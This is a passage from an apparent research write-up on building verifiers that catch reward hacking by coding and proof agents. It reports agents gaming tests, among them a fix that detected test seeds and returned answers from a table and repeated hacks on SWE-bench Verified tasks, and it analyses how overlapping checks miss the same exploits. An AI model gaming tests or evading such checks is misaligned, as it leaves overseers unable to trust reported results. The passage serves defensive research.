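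Behaviour also needs checking when the verdict feeds a reward, because if the detector misses even a few bad solutions, training can teach the agent to repeat them. SWE-smith trained an open coding agent on runs selected because they passed their tests. The 60 wrong fixes that Rajan found among those runs were therefore examples for the agent to imitate. One of them checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Ammanamanchi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Lean bug and recommend the strictest available verification whenever a proof earns a reward.

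The ability to retry has a similar effect, since an agent needs to find a weakness only once. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three separate runs, and 35 different tasks across all three. A check that seems adequate after one attempt can therefore be inadequate after several, and feedback about why an attempt failed makes a weakness easier to find. LLM2Cert limits the number of repair rounds but still returns detailed error messages. Returning them is fairly safe because an accepted proof must satisfy the kernel, however many attempts it took.

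These conditions can conflict. The file comparison in Countdown-Code is a simple rule that covers the whole loophole, so it stays adequate even if its result is used in a reward. The same is true of an allow-list that leaves code no way to use anything outside it. A rule that was acceptable only because misses did little harm loses that justification once training depends on it, because each miss then affects what the model learns. Before using an audit rule in a reward, a team should therefore test it against code that people or models have written to evade it.

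When running the code can settle a question, it is also better than asking a language model. Rajan had a model judge whether newly written tests blocked particular exploits. Of its yes verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 31 of those were correct. The tests were also unreliable, since 65 of the 105 that ran properly failed on the reference fix. Both kinds of error would have been harmful in training, and a few runs of the code exposed them.

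### Why several checks may not be enough

Most verifiers combine several checks, which helps only if one catches what another misses. Suppose each of two checks misses 20 percent of gaming. If the misses are unrelated, gaming gets past both 4 percent of the time. If they miss the same cases, it gets past both 20 percent of the time, and the second check adds nothing. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

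The delivery tests illustrate both possibilities. The honest test misses one planted fault and the assertion about an order of 60 misses six, but together they catch all ten. Adding a text search for `or True` to a rule that looks for the same construction in the syntax tree helps very little, because both miss `cost == 0 or cost != 0`.

Test suites written by different models can miss the same faults. In TestSuiteBench, the tests from Claude Opus 5 killed 54 percent of 12,130 mutants, while those from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each killed about 38 percent. If their misses had been independent, the three suites together would have killed about 82 percent. They killed only 59 percent, because the other two suites also missed most of the mutants that Claude's missed.

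Checks that work in different ways are more likely to catch what the others miss. Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks by damaging correct outputs, for instance by scaling the numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it accepted tables whose other contents were meaningless. The attacking model, which looked for shortcuts that an agent might take, had not hacked any of these five tasks. The damaged outputs exposed loose tolerances and numbers that the grader never read.

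In LLM2Cert, a text rule rejects known placeholders and commands, a fingerprint guards against changes to the statement, the kernel checks the proof, and a list of assumptions exposes hidden gaps. The text rule is the easiest check to evade, but it gives the agent a quick, specific error message, and a proof that gets past it still has to pass the other checks.

Training can make different checks miss more of the same hacks. An agent that earns a reward only by passing every check will learn whatever gets past all of them, so error rates measured before training may be too low. In tests by Wong and colleagues, training against one LLM judge also made the hacks harder for three other judges to recognise.

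False alarms also accumulate. If two checks each wrongly reject 5 percent of honest work, independently of each other, together they reject almost 10 percent. Adding a second check that misses the same gaming as the first can therefore reject more honest work without catching any more gaming.
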